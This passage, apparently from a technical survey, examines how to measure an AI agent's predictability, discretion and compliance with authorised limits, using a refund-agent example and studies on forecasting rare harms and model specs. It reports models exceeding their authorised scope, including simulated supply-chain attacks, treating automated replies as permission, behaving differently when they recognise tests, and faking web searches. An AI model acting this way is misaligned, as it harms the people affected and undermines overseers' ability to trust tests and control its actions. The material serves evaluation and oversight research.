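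To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with outcomes in larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method assumed that the scores of all queries followed a normal distribution.

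| Quantity forecast | Error when extending the tail | Error with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the alternative. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one occurrence could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

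Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a model can calculate it without generating any answers. An answer with the same instructions in a different order didn't count. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. About three-quarters of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

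They also tested choices between actions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different instructions about its role. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the alternative method. Where no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

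A forecast based on ten queries depends on which ten are in the test, and the method gives no margin of error. The largest comparisons covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a widely used model may receive billions of queries. Angell and colleagues later combined their own estimates with a similar forecast and predicted the worst cases among unseen queries well. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the unseen queries were probably rewordings of requests that were also in the test.

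The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A customer who discovers that a phrase produces an $80 refund will use it again and may tell others. The phrase could then go from appearing in one complaint in a million to one in a hundred, and the rate of forbidden refunds would rise with it, even though the policy had not changed.

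## Discretion under written rules and authorised limits

Discretion is choice made where the governing rules conflict, do not cover the case or call for judgement. To measure it, an observer has to work out what the rules imply in each case and compare that with what the policy did. The observer can calculate entropy, divergence, consistency and coverage without reading any rules.

### Three senses of discretion

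The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion", which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate with examples. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are. A baseball umpire has final authority to decide whether a runner reached the base before the ball. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men is not bound by any standard set by the person who gave the order. Dworkin called this last sense strong discretion and the other two weak. Even with strong discretion, the sergeant's choice can be criticized by other standards, such as fairness.

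The refund agent could have discretion in each sense. An instruction to refund "serious damage" requires the agent to use judgement, and an instruction to refund or decline "as you see fit" gives it no standard to apply. If nobody reviews its payments, its decisions are final.

An overseer can't distinguish these situations from a log of the agent's actions. An agent that refunds 60% of orders with cracked lids could be working under either instruction. Whether its decisions are final depends on the employer's review procedures, so the overseer has to check those. How much the agent's decisions vary doesn't show how much discretion it has either, since an agent with strong discretion may still refund every time.

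An observer who has a list of rules and can tell what each one favours in a given case can separate the cases the rules settle from those they leave open, and measure how the policy decides each kind.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures "alignment discretion", the latitude that annotators have in judging which of two responses is better. Annotators can be people or models, and developers train language models on their judgements.

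For a principle *c* and two responses, the principle-specific preference Pref*c* is 1 if the first response follows the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The annotator's own preference, Pref*a*, uses the same scale. The product of two preferences is therefore 1 if both are for the same response and −1 if they are for different responses.

The principles are in consensus if at least one has a preference and no two oppose each other. They conflict if at least two oppose each other, and they are indifferent if none has a preference. Three invented principles for the refund agent produce all of these cases.

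| First response | Second response | Help the customer | Keep to the $50 limit | Refer doubtful cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $50 today | Refund $50 next month | 1 | 0 | 0 | Consensus |
| Refund $50 | Refund $80 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Conflict |
| Refund $50 for doubtful damage | Escalate | 1 | 0 | −1 | Conflict |
| "I have refunded $50." | "$50 is on its way." | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

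Consensus leaves an annotator nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues treat any departure from it as arbitrary. An annotator's discretion arbitrariness is

$$DA(a) = \Pr\big(\text{some principle has } \mathrm{Pref}_a \times \mathrm{Pref}_c = -1 \;\big|\; \text{consensus},\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

Suppose the refund agent acts as the annotator and judges 22 pairs on which the principles are in consensus. It states no preference on two pairs and chooses against the principles on three. Its arbitrariness is 3/20, or 15%.

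Where two principles conflict, the supremacy of *c* over *c′* is how often the annotator sides with *c*:

$$PS_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Pref}_a \times \mathrm{Pref}_c = 1 \;\big|\; \mathrm{Pref}_c \times \mathrm{Pref}_{c'} = -1,\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

If helping the customer and keeping to the limit conflict in 40 pairs, and the agent favours the limit in 36, the limit's supremacy over helping is 0.9. Buyl and colleagues then fit a priority *w* to each principle, much as chess ratings are fitted to game results. The fitted probability that the agent favours principle *c* over *c*′ is 1/(1 + exp(*w*c′ − *w*c)), so a supremacy of 0.9 means that the limit's priority is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, higher than that of helping. If the agent also favours referral over helping in 60% of their conflicts, referral's priority is 0.41 higher than that of helping. The fit then predicts that the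 agent would favour the limit over referral 86% of the time, even if the two never conflict in the data.

In the other four pairs, the agent preferred the forbidden $80 refund, yet its arbitrariness is still 15%. The principles conflict because a larger payment helps the customer more, so breaking the limit counts as a legitimate use of discretion under this measure. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that some training schemes rank certain principles above all others, and that departing from such a ranking could be another form of arbitrariness, which they did not measure. An employer with a hard limit would therefore have to test compliance separately.

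### Arbitrariness in people and models

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the test portions of two public datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier project on collectively written AI constitutions, and GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured. The annotators were the original human labellers, reward models trained to predict human preferences, and language models prompted to choose between the responses.

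The principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The table also shows discretion discrepancy, the share of principle pairs that an annotator ranks in the opposite order to the human labels.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
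| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

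In their HH-RLHF labels, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came last, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

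The two reward models in the table ranked the principles much as people did, but the language models trained with them did not. Buyl and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may fail to pass human discretion on to the final model. However, reinforcement learning trained the models to write responses, while the test measured how they compared existing ones. Training could have changed what a model writes without changing its answers to such comparisons. Random choices would also give 50% arbitrariness, so the Llama-3 model's 50.3% on PKU may show only that it was a poor judge.

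A refund agent might say that it prefers a $50 refund to an $80 one and still pay $80 when a customer insists. To measure the discretion it exercises in practice, an overseer would have to compare each action it took with the permitted alternatives.

### The choice of principles and judge

GPT-4o scored less than 1% because its labels were compared with its own judgements of what each principle favoured. Every other row also depends on those judgements, so an annotator who disagrees with GPT-4o about what counts as cruel will appear arbitrary. The 28.9% for human labels therefore includes both departures from the principles and disagreements with GPT-4o about what they mean. Buyl and colleagues note that even deciding whether a response follows a single principle can require discretion.

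The list of principles matters just as much. If the employer removes "help the customer" from the list, the choice between a $50 and an $80 refund changes from a conflict to a consensus, and an agent that prefers $80 now counts as arbitrary even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Adding principles tends to reduce indifference but create conflicts. When all the other principles are indifferent, a single principle with a preference is enough for a consensus, so one badly chosen principle can settle many cases.

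Legal philosophers have a similar dispute. Dworkin argued that judges lack strong discretion even when no rule settles a case, because general principles still bind them. Whether a policy is free of any standard likewise depends on which standards the observer counts.

Buyl and colleagues also point out that courts develop precedents slowly and can correct them on review, whereas a deployed model can repeat the same choice in millions of conversations. An arbitrary preference in the training data may therefore have far more effect than a single arbitrary ruling.

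### Disagreement under a shared specification

Another way to find cases that the rules leave open is to look for requests that different models handle differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that an earlier study identified in conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs, such as task adherence and business optimisation, and had three language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also had versions written in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

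Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every answer on it. The disagreement score is

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \ldots, r_m^v\big)$$

where *r* is a model's score for value *v*, *m* is the number of models and SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 1.5 as high disagreement. If three of five models score 5 and the other two score 1, the disagreement is about 2. If 11 of 12 models score 5 and the last scores 1, it is only about 1.1, so the measure can miss a single model that behaves very differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted such outliers separately and found that Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most.

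Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged whether these five models' answers complied with the specification, although o3 was also one of the five models being judged. An answer was flagged if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
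|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Varied answers make it more likely that at least one breaks a rule. They should also make it more likely that at least one complies, so the rise in the last column is better evidence of a problem with the rules. In some examples Zhang and colleagues examined, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with restrictions on risky information, so either helping or refusing broke a rule. In others, the rules were too coarse. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the specification gave no basis for preferring those answers.

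Even so, in about 95% of the sampled scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, at least one model was not flagged. Disagreement can also have causes other than a gap in the rules. Some larger models refused a harmless programming request because it involved Rust's "unsafe" feature, while smaller models answered it correctly. Each model contributes only one score per value, so ordinary variation between runs or sensitivity to wording can add to the disagreement.

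The judges also disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One answer outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 found it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, a majority vote flagged all five models in 9.7% of cases, but the figure rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

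Agreement between models doesn't prove that a rule is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues read this as a breach of the specification's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, but the specification's commitment to factual accuracy supports the refusal. Models from one company also share training data and methods, which can lead them to behave the same way where the rules are vague. Five versions of the refund agent trained on the same past cases may all refund cracked lids, even though the rule doesn't specify whether a cracked lid counts as "serious damage".

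### Actions outside authorised scope

Some limits allow no discretion. The refund agent may not pay more than $50, however much a larger payment would help. An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions it has permission to take on a task. The simplest measure of compliance is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one action outside that scope. For the refund agent, this is the share of runs with a forbidden refund.

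Counting runs that contain violations can give a different impression from counting the violations themselves. Nine forbidden payments across ten runs affect 10% of runs if they all occur in one run, and 90% if each occurs in a different run. The result also depends on whether attempts count. If the payment software blocks every refund over $50, the agent never completes a forbidden payment, but its attempts still show what it would do without the block.

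A severity-weighted rate takes account of harm:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the severity of the worst unpermitted action in run *i*, from 0 for none to 1 for the most serious. Suppose one agent overpays by a dollar in 30% of runs, and another empties the refund account in 1%. If the overpayment has a severity of 0.01 and emptying the account has a severity of 1, the weighted rates are 0.003 and 0.01, so the second agent is worse. If the overpayment instead has a severity of 0.25, the lowest on the scale that Rabanser and colleagues used, the first agent's rate rises to 0.075 and it becomes the worse one. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity avoids this dependence on the weights.

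The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber tasks that require hacking, but it explains that each task has a defined scope and rules. The Decoder reported that, in results published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke these rules in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures include shortcuts and workarounds as well as explicitly prohibited actions.

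Such a rate also depends on how clearly the instructions state the scope. In a separate exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits. But the agents also had live internet access, and nobody had told them how they could use it. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

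In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation that tested whether models would attack software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates exclude runs in which a model took other unsanctioned steps but did not complete an attack.

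AISI tested Astra before its public release, without live systems and with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to conditions chosen to reveal the behaviour and doesn't estimate how often customers would see it. AISI's main caveat was that the model might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

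When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't explain those cases. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. In Dworkin's terms, Astra was told to use judgement in applying the limits, but it acted as if they no longer bound it. The two older models never asked, so asking for permission is not a reliable sign that a model will stay within scope.

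OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order, and OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes figures from OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Test | What counts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Any breach of a cyber task's rules | 11.4% | 12.6% | n/a |
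| OpenAI, launch of Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | n/a | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, September 2026 | Completed out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Depending on the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranges from 6.3% to 48%, and Astra is better or worse than Sol. Both rankings can be correct because the tests used different tasks and counted different actions. A rate of 0% on one kind of task is weak evidence about another kind, even when the sample is large enough to bound the first rate tightly.

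OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links OpenAI's decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had observed.

By December, AISI had tested another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a hardened simulated company network. It and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were instructed to attack the network, so these results measure capability and don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would attack systems without permission.

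## Which kinds of predictability matter for safety

A rate of rule-breaking measured in tests helps an overseer only if it indicates what the agent will do in use. A policy that exercises less latitude is not always easier to predict, because even one that always does the same thing can surprise its overseer. A highly varied policy can still be predictable in every respect the overseer cares about.

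### Predictability for a particular forecaster

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any forecaster in a given family can achieve with limited data, computing power and other resources. It gives the example of six hypothetical self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a forecaster can predict each one's failures well from that condition alone. Predicting the failures of two others requires knowing both conditions, and the last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture.

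A forecaster also has to specify which outcomes to distinguish. Actions whose effects are the same for the purpose at hand form a consequence class. For the refund agent, the employer might use only two classes, forbidden refunds and everything else.

Suppose a forecaster gives class *c* the probability *q*(*c*), while its true probability, given the same information, is *p*(*c*). The log loss is −log *q*(*c*) for the class that occurs, and its expected value is

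$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(c)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A forecaster's expected log loss is the entropy of the true distribution *p* plus the KL divergence from *p* to the forecast *q*. This follows from writing −log *q*(*c*) as −log *p*(*c*) + log(*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)) and averaging each part over *p*. The entropy remains even if the forecast is perfect, and the KL divergence is the extra loss from the forecaster's errors. For example, someone who knows that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time still has an expected loss of 0.61 nats.

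A forecaster who has seen only the refund agent's reference policy might expect a forbidden refund in 1% of cases. Policy B makes one every time, so the forecaster's loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, even though B's entropy is zero. Policy A has the highest entropy of the five policies, but it varies only among permitted actions, so the loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats.

For policy C, the forecast of 1% is exactly right. The expected loss of 0.056 nats is all entropy, so no forecaster with the same information could do better. Yet over 10,000 complaints the agent makes about 100 forbidden refunds. If each is for $80, it pays $3,000 more than the $50 limit allows. The log loss would be the same if the rare action emptied the company's account, so an overseer has to score severity separately, for instance by multiplying each class's probability by the harm it causes.

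A forecaster who learns what policy B does can predict every forbidden refund, which brings the prediction loss to zero without reducing the harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system that always produces the worst possible outcome is perfectly predictable, and therefore recommends balancing predictability against the quality of the outcomes.

How predictable an agent is depends as much on what the forecaster knows as on the agent's policy. Suppose an agent overpays on every complaint in a foreign currency, which makes up 1% of complaints, and never on the others. A forecaster who assigns a 1% chance of overpayment to every complaint has an expected loss of 0.056 nats per complaint. A forecaster who knows the pattern and can see the currency has a loss of zero.

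### From low latitude to safety

One argument for reducing latitude has three steps, each plausible but none true in general: a policy that scores low on entropy or variation does much the same thing each time, so its overseer can predict what it will do, and can therefore prevent any harm the prediction reveals.

A low score limits how much the consequences can vary, because grouping behaviour into consequence classes can't raise its entropy. If the entropy of an agent's whole output in one situation is at most 0.056 nats, so is the entropy of any set of classes based on that output. If the two classes are issuing the forbidden refund and not issuing it, the agent must issue it in at most 1% of runs or at least 99%, and a few runs will usually show which.

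The averages that researchers usually report can hide a single highly uncertain decision. The same action can also have different effects in different situations. An agent that always deletes the oldest file in a folder has zero action entropy, but it may delete an outdated draft in one folder and the only copy of the company's accounts in another.

Uniform behaviour can also make an agent easier to exploit. If policy D pays $50 for any photo of a cracked lid, a fraudster can submit the same photo 1,000 times and collect $50,000. Policy A would pay about a third of that.

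A fixed policy is also easier to learn about. A few runs of policy B are enough to reveal its behaviour on a given complaint, whereas even an overseer who knows everything about policy A has an expected loss of 1.10 nats when forecasting its action. But low entropy lowers only the best achievable loss, and an overseer's actual loss can still be high. The agent that overpays in foreign currency follows a fixed rule, but an employer who tests it only on dollar complaints won't discover that rule. Language models pose the same problem because they can receive far more prompts than anyone could test.

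Foreseeing a harm often makes it preventable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a system predictably works, and argues that knowing them can make even an unreliable system useful. An employer who knows about the foreign-currency problem can send those complaints to staff and let the agent handle the other 99%.

This remedy requires a forecast that identifies the dangerous cases. For policy C, the employer knows the rate of forbidden refunds but not which complaints will produce them. The employer would therefore have to check every payment before it goes out, and that check works without a forecast of the rate. Even an exact forecast is of little use if the overseer lacks the authority or time to stop the action.

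### A drone limited to certified controllers

Limiting a policy's available actions may make it safe without making it predictable. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tested this idea on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. The policy chose among sets of gains for a controller rather than controlling the rotors directly. Gains are the numbers that determine how strongly the controller corrects errors in position, speed and other quantities. Tsai and colleagues had certified in advance that each set stabilises the quadcopter.

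One experiment compared a drone policy trained by reinforcement learning with versions that sometimes or always chose gains at random. Each policy flew 40 ten-second runs. Pitch is the drone's forward or backward tilt.

| How the policy chose gains | Gain changes per run | Average reward | Mean peak pitch (radians) | Worst-case pitch (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the learned choice | 26.8 | −1,873 | 0.170 | 0.314 |
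| At random 10% of the time | 206.3 | −1,914 | 0.173 | 0.314 |
| At random 30% of the time | 514.8 | −2,143 | 0.171 | 0.320 |
| Always at random | 987.3 | −2,353 | 0.174 | 0.328 |

The random policy changed gains 37 times as often as the learned one, but its worst-case pitch was less than one degree greater. No run ended unsafely. The extra variation lowered the reward, which penalised tracking errors, effort and gain changes.

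Tsai and colleagues conclude that the certified set of gains provides the safety and that learning improves performance within it. The random policy stayed safe without learning anything from the rewards, so training can't explain its safety. But all four policies used the same certified gains, so the experiment doesn't show how much the restriction to those gains contributed. The policies may have stayed safe because the task was easy. Choosing at random from uncertified gains would have tested this.

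The mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover rapid switching between sets of gains. The proof gives each set its own energy-like quantity, which shrinks towards a small value while those gains stay in use. But switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make some systems unstable. A guarantee that covers switching would require either a single quantity that shrinks under every set or a long enough minimum time between changes. The paper describes such a minimum, but the random policy changed gains at nearly all of the 1,000 time steps in a run.

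Forty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7% for each policy, at 95% confidence. The simulation also used a fixed mass and known equations of motion, which may not describe a real drone with a worn motor or a faulty sensor.

The equivalent for the refund agent is payment software that rejects any refund over $50, which works equally well for policy A and policy B. A certified set is harder to define for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because the same command can be safe in one place and destructive in another.

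### How well people and models forecast behaviour

In 2022, developers could forecast a language model's average performance better than its particular abilities. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added data, parameters and computing power. But GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. Some behaviour also stayed hidden until someone found the right input. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, got the model to discuss any subject they liked.

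Later models were more consistent but still weren't safe to rely on. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models on five kinds of task, with 15 natural phrasings of each. Models tuned to follow instructions were correct more often and generally varied less between phrasings. People's sense of difficulty helped predict where models would fail, but with few exceptions, errors were not improbable even on the easiest questions. The tuned models also tended to give plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had given no usable answer, and people checking these wrong answers often accepted them. All the models dated from 2023 or earlier, and none used external tools.

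People's expectations also determine where they use a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to predict how it will do on other questions. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where those models would succeed.

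A developer might instead ask the model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such forecasts on 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model showed the behaviour under different conditions and correlated these rates with several kinds of forecast.

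| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

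Models therefore showed little special knowledge of themselves. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, they also gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description. The study's frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

The best forecasts came from other models' behaviour, but they worked only where models behave alike. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.89 for reward hacking and −0.09 for one of the tests of agents' policy violations. A company therefore can't assume that a new refund agent will break rules in the same situations as earlier ones. Even when the correlation is high, all the forecast rates could be far too low.

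Explanations of individual answers may be more informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which a forecaster predicts a model's answer to a changed question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. Any improvement from seeing the explanation measures how useful it was to that forecaster. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped in seven domains, and that models had an advantage in explaining themselves. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's result, because explaining one answer is a different task from estimating how often a behaviour occurs across many situations.

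Forecasters can also infer what a model will do from its other decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used some of a model's responses to estimate an underlying degree of belief, then used that estimate to predict other responses. In three domains, this explained 60% to 90% of the variation in highly capable models' decisions. Weaker models' decisions were noisier, so in this setting more capable models were more predictable.

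*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence on forecasts of real use. The researchers had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and, after release, compared these forecasts with the rates in real conversations. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covered only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods forecast.

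For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

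The method can also miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that a model recognises

A forecast based on tests can fail if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Often a test's format, such as an exam-style question, was enough to identify it.

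Suppose the refund agent could tell real cases from tests this well, and overpaid only when it took a case to be real. It would overpay in at most 1.1% of tests but in about 95% of real cases. Its behaviour in tests would look highly consistent, and running more of the same tests would give the same misleading result.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily do so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

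Overseers often look at what a model writes for signs that it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that not mentioning a test is not evidence that a model is unaware of it.

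*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in program code, during tests but not in real use. When the hints appear without any mention of a test, they suggest that the model has silently recognised that it is being tested.

When a model suspects it is being tested, the test is a better forecast of its behaviour in real use if the same suspicion would arise there. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An odd request that makes a model suspect a test should have the same effect in real use, so the test can still be representative. Suspicion caused by a fake file system arises only in the test, so it makes the forecast less reliable.

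Building tests from real conversations reduces the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because the simulation must also reproduce files, databases and websites.

### When a measure becomes a training target

A measure can stop being useful once developers train a policy to score well on it. If the refund agent is rewarded for taking the same action every time, policies B and D both earn the maximum. Training may also shift variation into behaviour the measure ignores. For example, if the reward depended only on the sequence of tool names, an agent that always called the refund tool would score perfectly even if half of its refunds were for a forbidden $80.

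Training a model to predict itself can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the predictions they had practised, but their behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. For example, an agent that escalates 20% of complaints might learn to report that figure, while the same training raises its actual rate to 30%.

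Training for better explanations can cause a similar problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from trained models helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

If developers penalise harmful acts only in tests that the policy can recognise, the policy may learn to behave well only in those tests. A developer who wants an independent check should keep some measures and cases out of training. Repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best on those cases would gradually turn them into a training target too.

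### Comparing the measures

The table applies the main measures to the refund agent. A run counts as successful if the agent stays within its rules, and each forbidden refund is assumed to be $80.

| Measure | Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over actions (nats) | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.09 | 4.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
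| Chance that two runs take the same action | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Number of different actions | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Entropy over two consequence classes (nats) | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Log loss of a 1% forecast (nats) | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Runs with a forbidden refund | 1% | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Average paid above the limit per 100 complaints | $30 | $0 | $3,000 | $30 | $0 |

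Only the last three rows rank the policies by how often they break the rule. One of these, the log loss, does so only because the forecaster expected few forbidden refunds. If the forecaster had expected them in 99% of cases, A's loss would be 4.61 nats and B's 0.01.

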